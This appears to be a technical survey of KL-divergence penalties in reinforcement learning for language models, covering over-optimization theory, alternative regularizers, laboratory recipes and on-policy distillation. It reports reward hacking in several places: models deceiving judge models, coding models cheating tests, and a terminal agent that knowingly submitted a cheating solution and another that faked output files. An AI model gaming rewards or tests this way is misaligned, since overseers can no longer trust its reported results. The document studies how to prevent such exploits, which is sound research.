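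Stopping early prevents harm if training stops near the peak, but the designer needs the gold score or human ratings to find it. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare training methods. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, has a KL divergence from the starting model of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. In the experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model for the same gain in gold score.

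The researchers warn that their result on the KL penalty may depend heavily on the training settings. Their algorithm already limited how far each update could move from the latest policy, and this seemed to reduce over-optimization more than the KL penalty did. The gold model also leaves out errors in human judgement, so this setup can't reproduce failures like that of the summarizers that learned to copy whole sentences, which exploited a habit of the labellers.

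Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a similar result with newer models. They trained a smaller judge to predict the scores of their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the smaller judge's scores with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by the gold judge's scores, was similar at every weight.

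Training with smaller judges that reasoned before scoring produced models with high gold scores. But Liu and colleagues found that these models had learned to write answers that deceived the gold judge too, so a high gold score can come from reward hacking. One of the models beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have helped.

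### Rare outputs with extreme scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty can protect against reward errors even in principle. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an output and X is the error.

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain worthless output once in a billion samples, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000. All other outputs average zero. A new policy writes the worthless output 1% of the time and otherwise acts like the reference. Its KL divergence from the reference is

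0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats

The average reward rises by 10, while the penalty at a beta of 0.1 is only 0.015. Beta would have to exceed 66 for the penalty to outweigh this gain. The new policy is no more useful than the reference, since 99% of its outputs are the same as before and the rest are worthless.

How cheap such a change can get depends on how quickly outputs become rarer as their scores rise. The table gives the KL cost of adding 10 to the average reward with outputs that score t, for two ways in which their reference probability might fall:

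| Score t | Share of outputs needed | KL if the probability is 1/t³ | KL if the probability is e⁻ᵗ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the third column, the policy can get the same reward with almost no KL penalty by using rarer and more extreme outputs. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, as 1/t³ does. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. For such a reward, the formula for the reward-tilted reference doesn't give a valid distribution, because the sum Z that should rescale the probabilities is infinite at every beta.

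When the tails are light, as in the last column, limiting the KL divergence also limits the gain in reward. If the error is independent of the true utility as well, and utility has no upper limit, the penalty works well, and the true utility of the optimal policy rises without limit as the designer lowers beta.

Independence is a strong condition. Suppose the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers get large errors. Among answers with very high rewards, mediocre ones with large positive errors then far outnumber excellent ones, so selecting for very high rewards yields answers that are no better on average than unselected ones.

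To check for heavy tails, the team examined two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails. The team also searched for strings of tokens with very high scores. The highest-scoring string was so improbable under the Llama model that writing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

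Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain why the gold score fell in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depended on the quality of the answer. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why preference training succeeds.

Training may also fail to find a catastrophic policy that exists in theory. An agent learns from the outputs it samples, and it would need about a billion samples to see a one-in-a-billion output once. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce another error. For instance, a share-trading agent would learn to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

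### What an imitator can't rule out

The reference policy can introduce error because it only approximates the people it learned from. Pretraining keeps KL(people ‖ reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ reference) small. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) points out that KL(policy ‖ people) can still be large even when both are small.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but the reference gives it a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule it out. KL(people ‖ reference) is then only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the reference gets no penalty, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action that people never take.

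A more careful imitator would still have this problem. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that might describe the demonstrator. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^-n, and the imitator then updates the weights based on how well each program predicts the demonstrator's recorded actions.

For any program that fits the record and any event that has never happened, there is a second program that acts exactly like the first until the event happens and maximizes the agent's reward from then on. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so the record is no evidence for one over the other. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.

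The imitator therefore always assigns some probability to reward-maximizing behavior after the event. An agent that waits for the event and then behaves this way has a KL divergence of at most Δ × log 2 nats from the imitator, where Δ is the number of extra bits of code needed to specify the change in behavior. If Δ is 100, the total is at most 69 nats, however long the agent acts. More training data only makes the simplest unprecedented events more complex, and does so extremely slowly.

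The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model. Mixtral generated the student's side of a conversation and also served as the reference policy. The agent generated the teacher's side and received a reward between 0 and 1 for positive sentiment in each of the student's replies. The team built a hard limit into the agent's network, instead of using a penalty, to cap the KL divergence over the whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

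The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which the sentiment classifier scored as neutral (0.5). With a KL divergence of 20 nats, the agent could stay silent for the rest of the conversation, but with 10 nats it managed this only part of the time.

Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral predicts more of them, so further silence adds almost none. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the agent was silent at least as often. A per-token average makes this pattern hard to see, since 10 nats over a 256-token conversation is only 0.04 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the total.

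A KL divergence of 10 nats allows for behavior as rare as one in 22,000 conversations, but the team doubt that the teacher keeps saying nothing in even that share of real ones. The agent's behavior was therefore probably further from people's than from Mixtral's. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose Mixtral's own conversations over the agent's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20. The failure was mild, and it doesn't show that reward-maximizing behavior is generally simple, as the theorem's worst case requires. But like the sign-flip incident, it suggests that a modest KL budget allows a large change in behavior.

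To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the set includes the true demonstrator, the reference never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator would. A limit on KL(policy ‖ reference) then also limits KL(policy ‖ demonstrator). The probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to build such an imitator for a language model, so they could not test it.

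### Penalizing unusual states

A KL penalty on actions can also fail to prevent small changes that add up. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained an agent to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The agent can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time, which barely changes its action probabilities but eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

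Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to the penalty. The first is to compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, instead of comparing their action probabilities within the states the new policy visits. The second is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P ‖ Q) = average under P of ( P/Q − 1 )

The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of the probabilities instead of its logarithm, so it rises much faster when a policy does something the reference almost never does. In the one-in-a-billion example, the KL divergence is 0.15 and the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

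They also proved a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. With r = 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1, the worthless output adds 10 to the proxy reward, but the square root is about 138. A designer who maximizes the right-hand side would therefore reject it. Whenever the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved, although the theorem doesn't promise that training can find such a policy.

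The team tested the penalties in five environments where they knew the true reward. Higher numbers are better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin (thousands) | Chat | Watering robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
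| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the collapse in all five environments. But in the pandemic and insulin tasks it gave no real improvement over the reference policy, so there it mainly kept the agent from learning anything. Penalizing states as well as actions improved the results in every environment except the chat task, where the two penalties are the same because the model writes a single answer. The small difference between KL and chi-squared in the chat task is within the variation between runs.

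Each number is the median of five runs at the best penalty weight for that method. A designer who doesn't know the true reward could not choose the weight this way. The state penalty is also harder to apply, because the agent can't directly compute how often each policy visits a state. A second network must estimate this by learning to distinguish the two policies' experience.

### Two references, and references that move

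In long training runs, the starting model can become a poor reference because good answers are improbable under it. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, add a second reference, which is the latest version of the policy itself. A weight α divides the penalty between the starting model π₀ and the latest policy π_t. Together the two penalties equal a single KL penalty toward the blend

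π_ref = π₀^α × π_t^(1−α) / C

where C makes the probabilities sum to one. The blend moves toward better answers as the policy improves, so it holds the policy back less than the starting model would.

If training converges, the policy and its second reference become the same. The optimal policy is then the starting model reweighted by exp(reward / (α × beta)), so the lasting effect is a weaker penalty toward the starting model, with weight α × beta. In one set of tests, He and colleagues used a beta of 0.05 and varied α. At α = 0.1, the lasting weight is only 0.005.

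Their method beat the starting model's answers in 92% of comparisons on average across three tasks, while the best standard method won 85%. The judge was a different model from the one that supplied the training rewards, so the result is less likely to reflect hacking of that reward. When the team set α to zero, which removed the starting model, the answers became needlessly long and 8% of them never reached an end marker. Even weak anchoring to the starting model seems to have prevented this kind of hacking.

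Another option is to keep one reference but periodically reset it to the current policy. In theory, this also just weakens the penalty, since k rounds at beta are equivalent to one round at beta/k. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that resets raised the true reward higher than any reduction in beta did.

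They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, again with a larger reward model as the gold standard. For a model with 1 billion parameters, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%. Resets also produced large gains for two of the other three models, but made almost no difference for the last, which already won 82% of comparisons.

The theory describes the best policy for each objective, but real training usually stops before reaching it. Two methods with the same optimum can therefore produce very different policies during training. Ackermann and colleagues observed that after each reset the reward rose quickly and the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update, became large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. The proxy reward model also became more accurate on the answers the policy was now producing, so the next round began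 with a more reliable reward.

Their explanation is that long training after the reward levels off moves the policy into flat regions, where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward, while hacked rewards tend to lie on sharp peaks. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, but in the new experiments it also depended on the route the policy took.

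Resets are an unreliable defence, however. In a later test on general instructions, they did slightly better than a fixed KL penalty for one model size and worse for the other two. They also add no new information about what people want, whereas retraining the reward model on fresh labels does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates that spreading training over k rounds of such retraining would add b × d × log k to the gold score, if a and b stay the same from round to round.

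### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

If flat regions are what make resets useful, a designer can aim for them directly. Ackermann and colleagues use gradient regularization, which maximizes

average reward − γ × ‖gradient of the average reward‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Near a sharp peak, a small change in the policy causes a large change in reward, so the gradient is large. If similar answers have similar true quality, such a peak is probably an error in the reward. The method has no reference policy and doesn't limit how far the model moves.

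The training software estimates the effect of the new term by computing the gradient twice, the second time with slightly shifted weights. In one experiment, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

The team compared the methods on general instructions and on school mathematics problems. For mathematics, the reward came either from an exact check of the final answer or from a small language model that acted as a judge. The results are win rates against reference answers for the instructions, and true accuracy for the mathematics:

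| Training | Instructions, 1.5B model | Instructions, 3B model | Exact check, 0.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 21.7% | 44.2% | 52.1% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 52.8% | 44.2% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 29.2% | 59.2% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

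The KL penalty made the largest difference for the 1.5B model with the judge. Without regularization, the model learned to exploit the judge and got almost every problem wrong. With the penalty, it did much better than before training. But when an exact check replaced the judge for the 0.5B model, the penalty lowered accuracy by eight points. That reward left much less to exploit, so the penalty mostly limited useful learning.

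These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that no penalty weight made much difference. One possible reason is that the exploits in the mathematics runs relied on odd formatting that the starting model seldom produced, so they incurred a large KL penalty. An exploit that looks like ordinary writing would incur a much smaller one.

Gradient regularization did best in every column, but it could steer the policy into a broad, flat region where the reward model is wrong. The team did not see this happen. Their theory also assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits a mathematics problem with one right answer.

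### Exploits that pass the same test

When a reward only records pass or fail, an exploit that passes gets the same reward as an honest solution. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that under a KL penalty, the ratio between two outputs' optimal probabilities depends only on their reference probabilities and the difference in their rewards. When the rewards are equal, the penalty therefore preserves the reference policy's mix of honest solutions and exploits. Suppose the reference solves a problem honestly 9% of the time, passes with an exploit 1% of the time and fails otherwise. With a weak penalty (a low beta), the trained model nearly always passes, but 10% of its passing answers are still exploits. Without a penalty, every mix of passing answers has the same reward, so the details of training determine which mix the model ends up with.

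*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) suggests that a KL penalty can either limit reward hacking or preserve it, depending on the training setup. In one setting, exploits became rarer when the model was trained without a strong penalty. Raising the penalty coefficient, beta, to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%, because it pulled the model back to its original mix of exploits and other answers. With a different training algorithm, the share of exploits rose from 5% to 100%, and accuracy fell from 93% to zero. A pull toward the original mix would probably have helped there.

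In coding tasks, models can learn to cheat the tests that grade them. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without regularization cheated and gave a wrong solution in 49.8% of its responses. A method that includes a reverse KL penalty reduced this rate. But if a model already cheats before reinforcement learning begins, a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point also helps preserve the cheating.

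## Training reasoning and agentic models without the KL penalty

Developers added the KL penalty to preference training because the reward was only a network's estimate of what people want. They now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Several laboratories have weakened or dropped the penalty in this kind of training.

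### Rewards from a checker

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer has −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

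GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, which keeps the advantage calculation simple.

With a right-or-wrong reward, part of the penalty is a charge for learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows this by splitting up the KL divergence. If the model is wrong with probability p and the reference with probability p_ref, then

KL(policy ‖ reference) = p log(p/p_ref) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p_ref)) + (1 − p) × KL_right + p × KL_wrong

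KL_right measures how differently the two models spread their probability among right answers, and KL_wrong does the same for wrong ones. The first two terms depend only on how often each model is right, so they add to the KL penalty when a model is right more often than its reference.

The KL penalty matters most on hard problems. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(10), or about 22,000, but still solves it only 2% of the time. At a beta of 0.05, it solves the problem 99.8% of the time.

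### What the laboratories did

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty in its training objective but varies its strength by subject. For mathematics, DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, could give better results. The Chinese company Z.ai removed the KL term when training its open-weight model on mathematics, science, code and tool use, "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026). According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

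In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal, both with and without a KL penalty. The reward depended only on the outcome. Training often became unstable, and many runs collapsed after about 300 updates. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe, but agents trained with it earned less reward than those trained without it. The team noticed this during development rather than in a systematic comparison. Their final recipe sets beta to zero and uses other measures to keep training stable, including groups of 32 attempts and higher numerical precision in the network's last layer. It raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 21% to 33%. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a more recent method for terminal agents, also trains without a KL penalty.

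### Drift from the start and drift from the sampler

The KL penalty limits how far a model drifts from its starting point. In large training systems, the model that generates the answers can also differ from the one being updated. One program, built for speed, generates the answers, and another computes the updates. The two can give the same token slightly different probabilities because they do the arithmetic differently, and the first may also be using weights that are several updates old. The update formula assumes that the answers came from the current model, so a large mismatch can push training in the wrong direction.

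Long tasks make this worse. Ivison and colleagues' agents often needed more than 20 turns per task. Instability grew after 10 turns, and pilot runs with fewer than five turns did not have the problem. Lambert, who worked on the project, argues that drift from the sampler has become the main cause of failure in training agents, and that developers have therefore shifted their attention to it:

| Recipe | KL penalty toward a reference | Limit on drift from the sampler |
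| --- | --- | --- |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by subject | Skips below-average answers that have become much less likely since the model wrote them |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | None | Skips tokens whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of 2 between the two programs |
| Kimi K2 to K3, according to Lambert | None | Skips tokens when the log of the probability ratio is outside a set interval |
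| *Tmax* | None | Skips tokens whose probability has shifted by more than about 0.1 |

The last rule comes from an algorithm called DPPO. Standard GRPO limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, which is within the range even though the model's behavior has changed a lot. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0003 gives a ratio of 3, which is outside the range, although almost nothing has changed. DPPO bases its limit on the size of the shift instead, so it would restrict the first change and allow the second.

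A KL term can limit this second kind of drift too. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains networks from scratch, so it has no useful starting model to anchor to. Instead, it penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the current batch. Without that penalty, training collapsed when rewards came only at the end, and errors increased.

An ordinary penalty toward the starting model can have a similar effect. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models on answers that were up to ten updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, and a beta of only 0.005 stabilized it. This may be why the penalty made the terminal agents' collapses less severe. But it is an indirect remedy, because it pulls the model toward its starting point even when the sampler and the updated model match exactly.

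### Why an unpenalized model can stay close

When beta is zero, the objective does not include the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the model can then forget what it knew. Yet models trained this way often keep most of their old skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why in *RL's Razor*.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained some copies by GRPO, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others by supervised learning on example answers. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare copies that had learned the new task equally well. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, common sense and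 programming. They tested the robot models on opening and closing drawers.

With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks barely changed as the model got better at the new one. Supervised learning could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but only by losing old skills. The loss was largest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a large drop on the old tasks.

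To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task that they could train to completion many times. A network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity (even or odd), so many different policies are perfect. The network had also learned to recognize pictures of clothing, and the team measured how much of that ability it lost.

Suppose that, when shown a 4, the network initially answers "4" half the time, "2" a fifth of the time and an odd digit otherwise. The closest perfect policy drops the odd answers and keeps the other two in the ratio 5 to 2. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is log(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. A supervised dataset might label every such picture "2", and training on it would lead to a policy 1.61 nats away. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the network gives, and it gives "4" most often. Even if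 the network ended up answering "4" every time, the divergence would be 0.69 nats.

In this task, the KL divergence on the new task's inputs predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, and the relationship was the same for both training methods. (The team measured KL(start ‖ trained), the opposite order to the usual penalty.) When the supervised labels came from the closest perfect policy, supervised learning forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. So reinforcement learning's advantage came from ending at a policy closer to the starting model. Lambert adds that, in a further comparison, the effect came from training on the model's own answers, and penalizing wrong ones made no visible difference.

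KL divergence explained less of the forgetting in the language models, where the R² was 0.71. The study also compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning rather than with penalized reinforcement learning, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from adding a penalty. In NetHack, unanchored reinforcement learning destroyed most of the pretrained policy's skill. For GLM-5, Z.ai added a final distillation stage to recover abilities that earlier stages had weakened, rather than relying on implicit closeness.

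### New abilities or likelier old ones

If training a model on its own answers keeps it close to the original model, the training may only make solutions the original could already produce more likely. Researchers test this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so a trained model that solves it reliably hasn't necessarily learned anything new. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that, given enough attempts, original models solved more problems than their trained versions.

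Researchers on the other side point to longer training. ProRL (2025) kept a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference to a more recent model, and its developers reported that the trained model solved problems the original model had failed at every attempt. According to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, the penalty kept the long run stable and the resets stopped the penalty from hurting performance. However, a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, so such results can't rule out that the original model already had the ability.

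Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this uncertainty by writing all the pretraining data themselves. Their small language models played text puzzles in which, for example, a key opens a chest 80% of the time. Occasionally the rule changes and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, there is a 57% chance that a reliable rule has changed, so switching to the hammer is more likely to work. The team controlled how often the pretraining games showed this switch, then trained the models with GRPO without a KL penalty.

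Most runs with small groups learned the switch when the games showed it in one of every 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs did when the games showed it in one of every 232, or less often. Training even cut the small probability that the models gave the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards. A KL penalty would probably have slowed this loss, but it would also have slowed the model's progress once it began to learn the switch.

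With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did learn the rare switch. Success depended on how many groups would contain at least one attempt that switched and won, a number the team could estimate before training. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch, and about 80 gave it a 90% chance. A switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original amount of training for an even chance.

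Learning was also nearly all or nothing. In 138 of 210 runs, the model didn't learn to switch tools for any of the nine tested rules, and in 53 it learned to switch for all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures.

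These results support part of each position. Training could not reinforce a habit that never succeeded, but once a habit had succeeded often enough, the model began using it in cases where it had never tried it before. Whether this is a new ability depends on whether "ability" means the habit or the problems it solves. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the puzzles were much simpler than mathematics or programming.

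### Estimating the penalty

Laboratories that keep the penalty must estimate it from sampled tokens, and common ways of doing so can train the model differently. For a sampled token, let u be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the trained model. The three usual estimators are

k1 = −log u

k2 = (log u)² / 2

k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 and k3 both average to the KL divergence over many samples. k3 became popular because it is usually less noisy when the two models are close, and GRPO uses it. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the penalty estimates the KL divergence well.

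In this example, a model chooses between two tokens, A and B, and the reference picks A 25% of the time. The network gives A a score, which it converts into a probability. The table shows the average push on that score, first when the model picks A less often than the reference and then when it picks A more often. A positive number is a push toward the reference.

| Estimator and place | Model picks A 1% of the time | Model picks A 75% of the time |
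| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward (correct gradient) | +0.035 | +0.41 |
| k2 in the loss | +0.035 | +0.41 |
| k3 in the loss | +0.24 | +0.50 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.21 | −0.09 |

With k1 in the loss, the updates from A and B cancel out on average, leaving only noise. With k3 in the reward, the penalty moves the model further from the reference in this example. k3 is positive whether A is too common or too rare, so when A's probability is 1%, the model receives a large penalty of 20.8 each time it picks A and learns to pick it even less.

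k3 in the loss pushes the right way but follows the gradient of the forward KL. It overreacts to tokens that the model has nearly abandoned. Each time the model picks A at 1%, k3 in the loss multiplies the gradient of A's log-probability by −24, where the correct factor is −3.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* identifies these oversized updates as a source of instability and corrects them by multiplying k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. The gradient of that ratio adds the missing 20.8 to −24, which gives the correct −3.2.

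Liu and colleagues treated a whole answer as one action and proved that using k2 in the loss matches using k1 in the reward. Applying k2 to each token separately still ignores how a token affects later divergence, an omission that Czarnecki and colleagues studied in kickstarting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites two other papers that recommend k2 because the gradient of k3 is biased.

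Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every beta they tried, and putting k1 in the loss made several runs unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward did better. At a beta of 0.05, Qwen scored 64.0% on a mathematics test with k1 in the reward and 61.3% with k3 in the loss. On college physics, which was not part of the training, it scored 50.8% and 42.9% respectively. But both stable options gave better results with a smaller beta, which fits the laboratories' decision to weaken the penalty.

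Estimating the KL over whole answers raises another problem, because k3 contains a ratio of probabilities that can become very large. If an answer's log-probability is 10 nats higher under the reference than under the policy being trained, k3 is about 22,000, while k2 is 50. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared all three estimators on Sudoku, using a diffusion language model, which doesn't write strictly from left to right, and found k2 the most robust.

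### Whether checkable rewards need less anchoring

Lambert argues that the KL penalty is becoming less important because verifiable rewards are "much less prone to overoptimization than reward models". This is plausible when the checker compares a final answer with the correct one. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the penalty lowered accuracy when the reward was an exact check, but prevented a collapse when the reward came from a language model judge.

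Many rewards that developers call verifiable are less exact. Even in its reasoning stage, GLM-5 got some of its right-or-wrong rewards from judge models. A program's tests can also miss many errors. Ivison and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, audit their 14,601 automatically generated terminal tasks. It flagged 76% for having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and another 11% for leaving the answer or the tests where the agent could find them. It found only 8% to be free of problems. The team then had the same model repair most of the flawed tasks and discarded the rest.

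A light check of their trained 9-billion-parameter agent on Terminal-Bench found two clear cases of attempted cheating. In one, the agent was supposed to recover a cipher's key by attacking the cipher, but it imported the key from the program's memory instead. It noted in its reasoning that this solution "cheats", then submitted it. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and filled in the results by hand. The benchmark's tests caught both attempts. Weaker tests in training could have rewarded similar behavior, and such cheating can become common. The coding model in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* cheated in about half its responses.

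Some evidence favors keeping a small KL penalty when rewards can't be fully verified. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trains agents to operate apps and websites with such rewards. The agents' choices quickly lost variety without a KL penalty, while a small penalty kept variety steady and made scores on recorded tasks a better predictor of success in live use.

The small penalties in current use are too weak to stop an exploit that the starting model already uses occasionally. Suppose the starting model cheats on a task 1% of the time and otherwise fails. Cheating every time adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence. At a beta of 0.001, which *Target Policy Optimization* uses for school mathematics, the penalty is 0.0046, while passing the test earns a reward of 1. Beta would have to be about 0.22 to cancel that reward. Since that would penalize an equally rare honest solution just as much, fixing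 the tests is more effective against such exploits than anchoring the model.

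## On-policy distillation, where the teacher supplies the reward

Some laboratories dropped the KL term, but others kept it and dropped the task reward instead. In on-policy distillation, a language model (the student) writes its own answers and is rewarded only for how closely each token matches what another model (the teacher) would have written. Training therefore needs no checker or reward model. Kevin Lu described the method in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), building on work by Alibaba's Qwen team and others. In software that already has a KL penalty, implementing the method can take one line of code, which replaces the reference policy with the teacher.

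### Scoring an answer token by token

The student first writes answers to a batch of prompts. The teacher then reads each answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each token at that point in the text. The reward for a token y is

reward = log π_teacher(y | text so far) − log π_student(y | text so far)

A reinforcement learning update then makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely. The average reward over the tokens the student might write next is −KL(student ‖ teacher), which is highest when the two models agree.

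Suppose the question is 5 + 2 × 3, and the student adds before multiplying and writes "7 × 3 = 21". With invented probabilities, three of its tokens score as follows:

| Token | Probability under student | Probability under teacher | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| × | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.47 |
| 21 | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |

The penalty falls on "7", where the student went wrong, whereas a checker would only have marked the whole answer as wrong. The wrong result, "21", gets a slightly positive reward because the teacher would also write it after "7 × 3 =". Lu found the same pattern in a real answer, where the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not to the wrong final answer.

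Lu set the discount to zero, so each token's reward affects only that token. In practice this makes the reward an auxiliary loss, like the one in kickstarting but with a reverse KL. Lu considers a higher discount more mathematically correct but found it did not improve results.

### What it costs

Lu reports the Qwen team's comparison on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems in mathematics. The team first trained a model on recorded answers from larger models, then continued in one of two ways:

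| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded answers only | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

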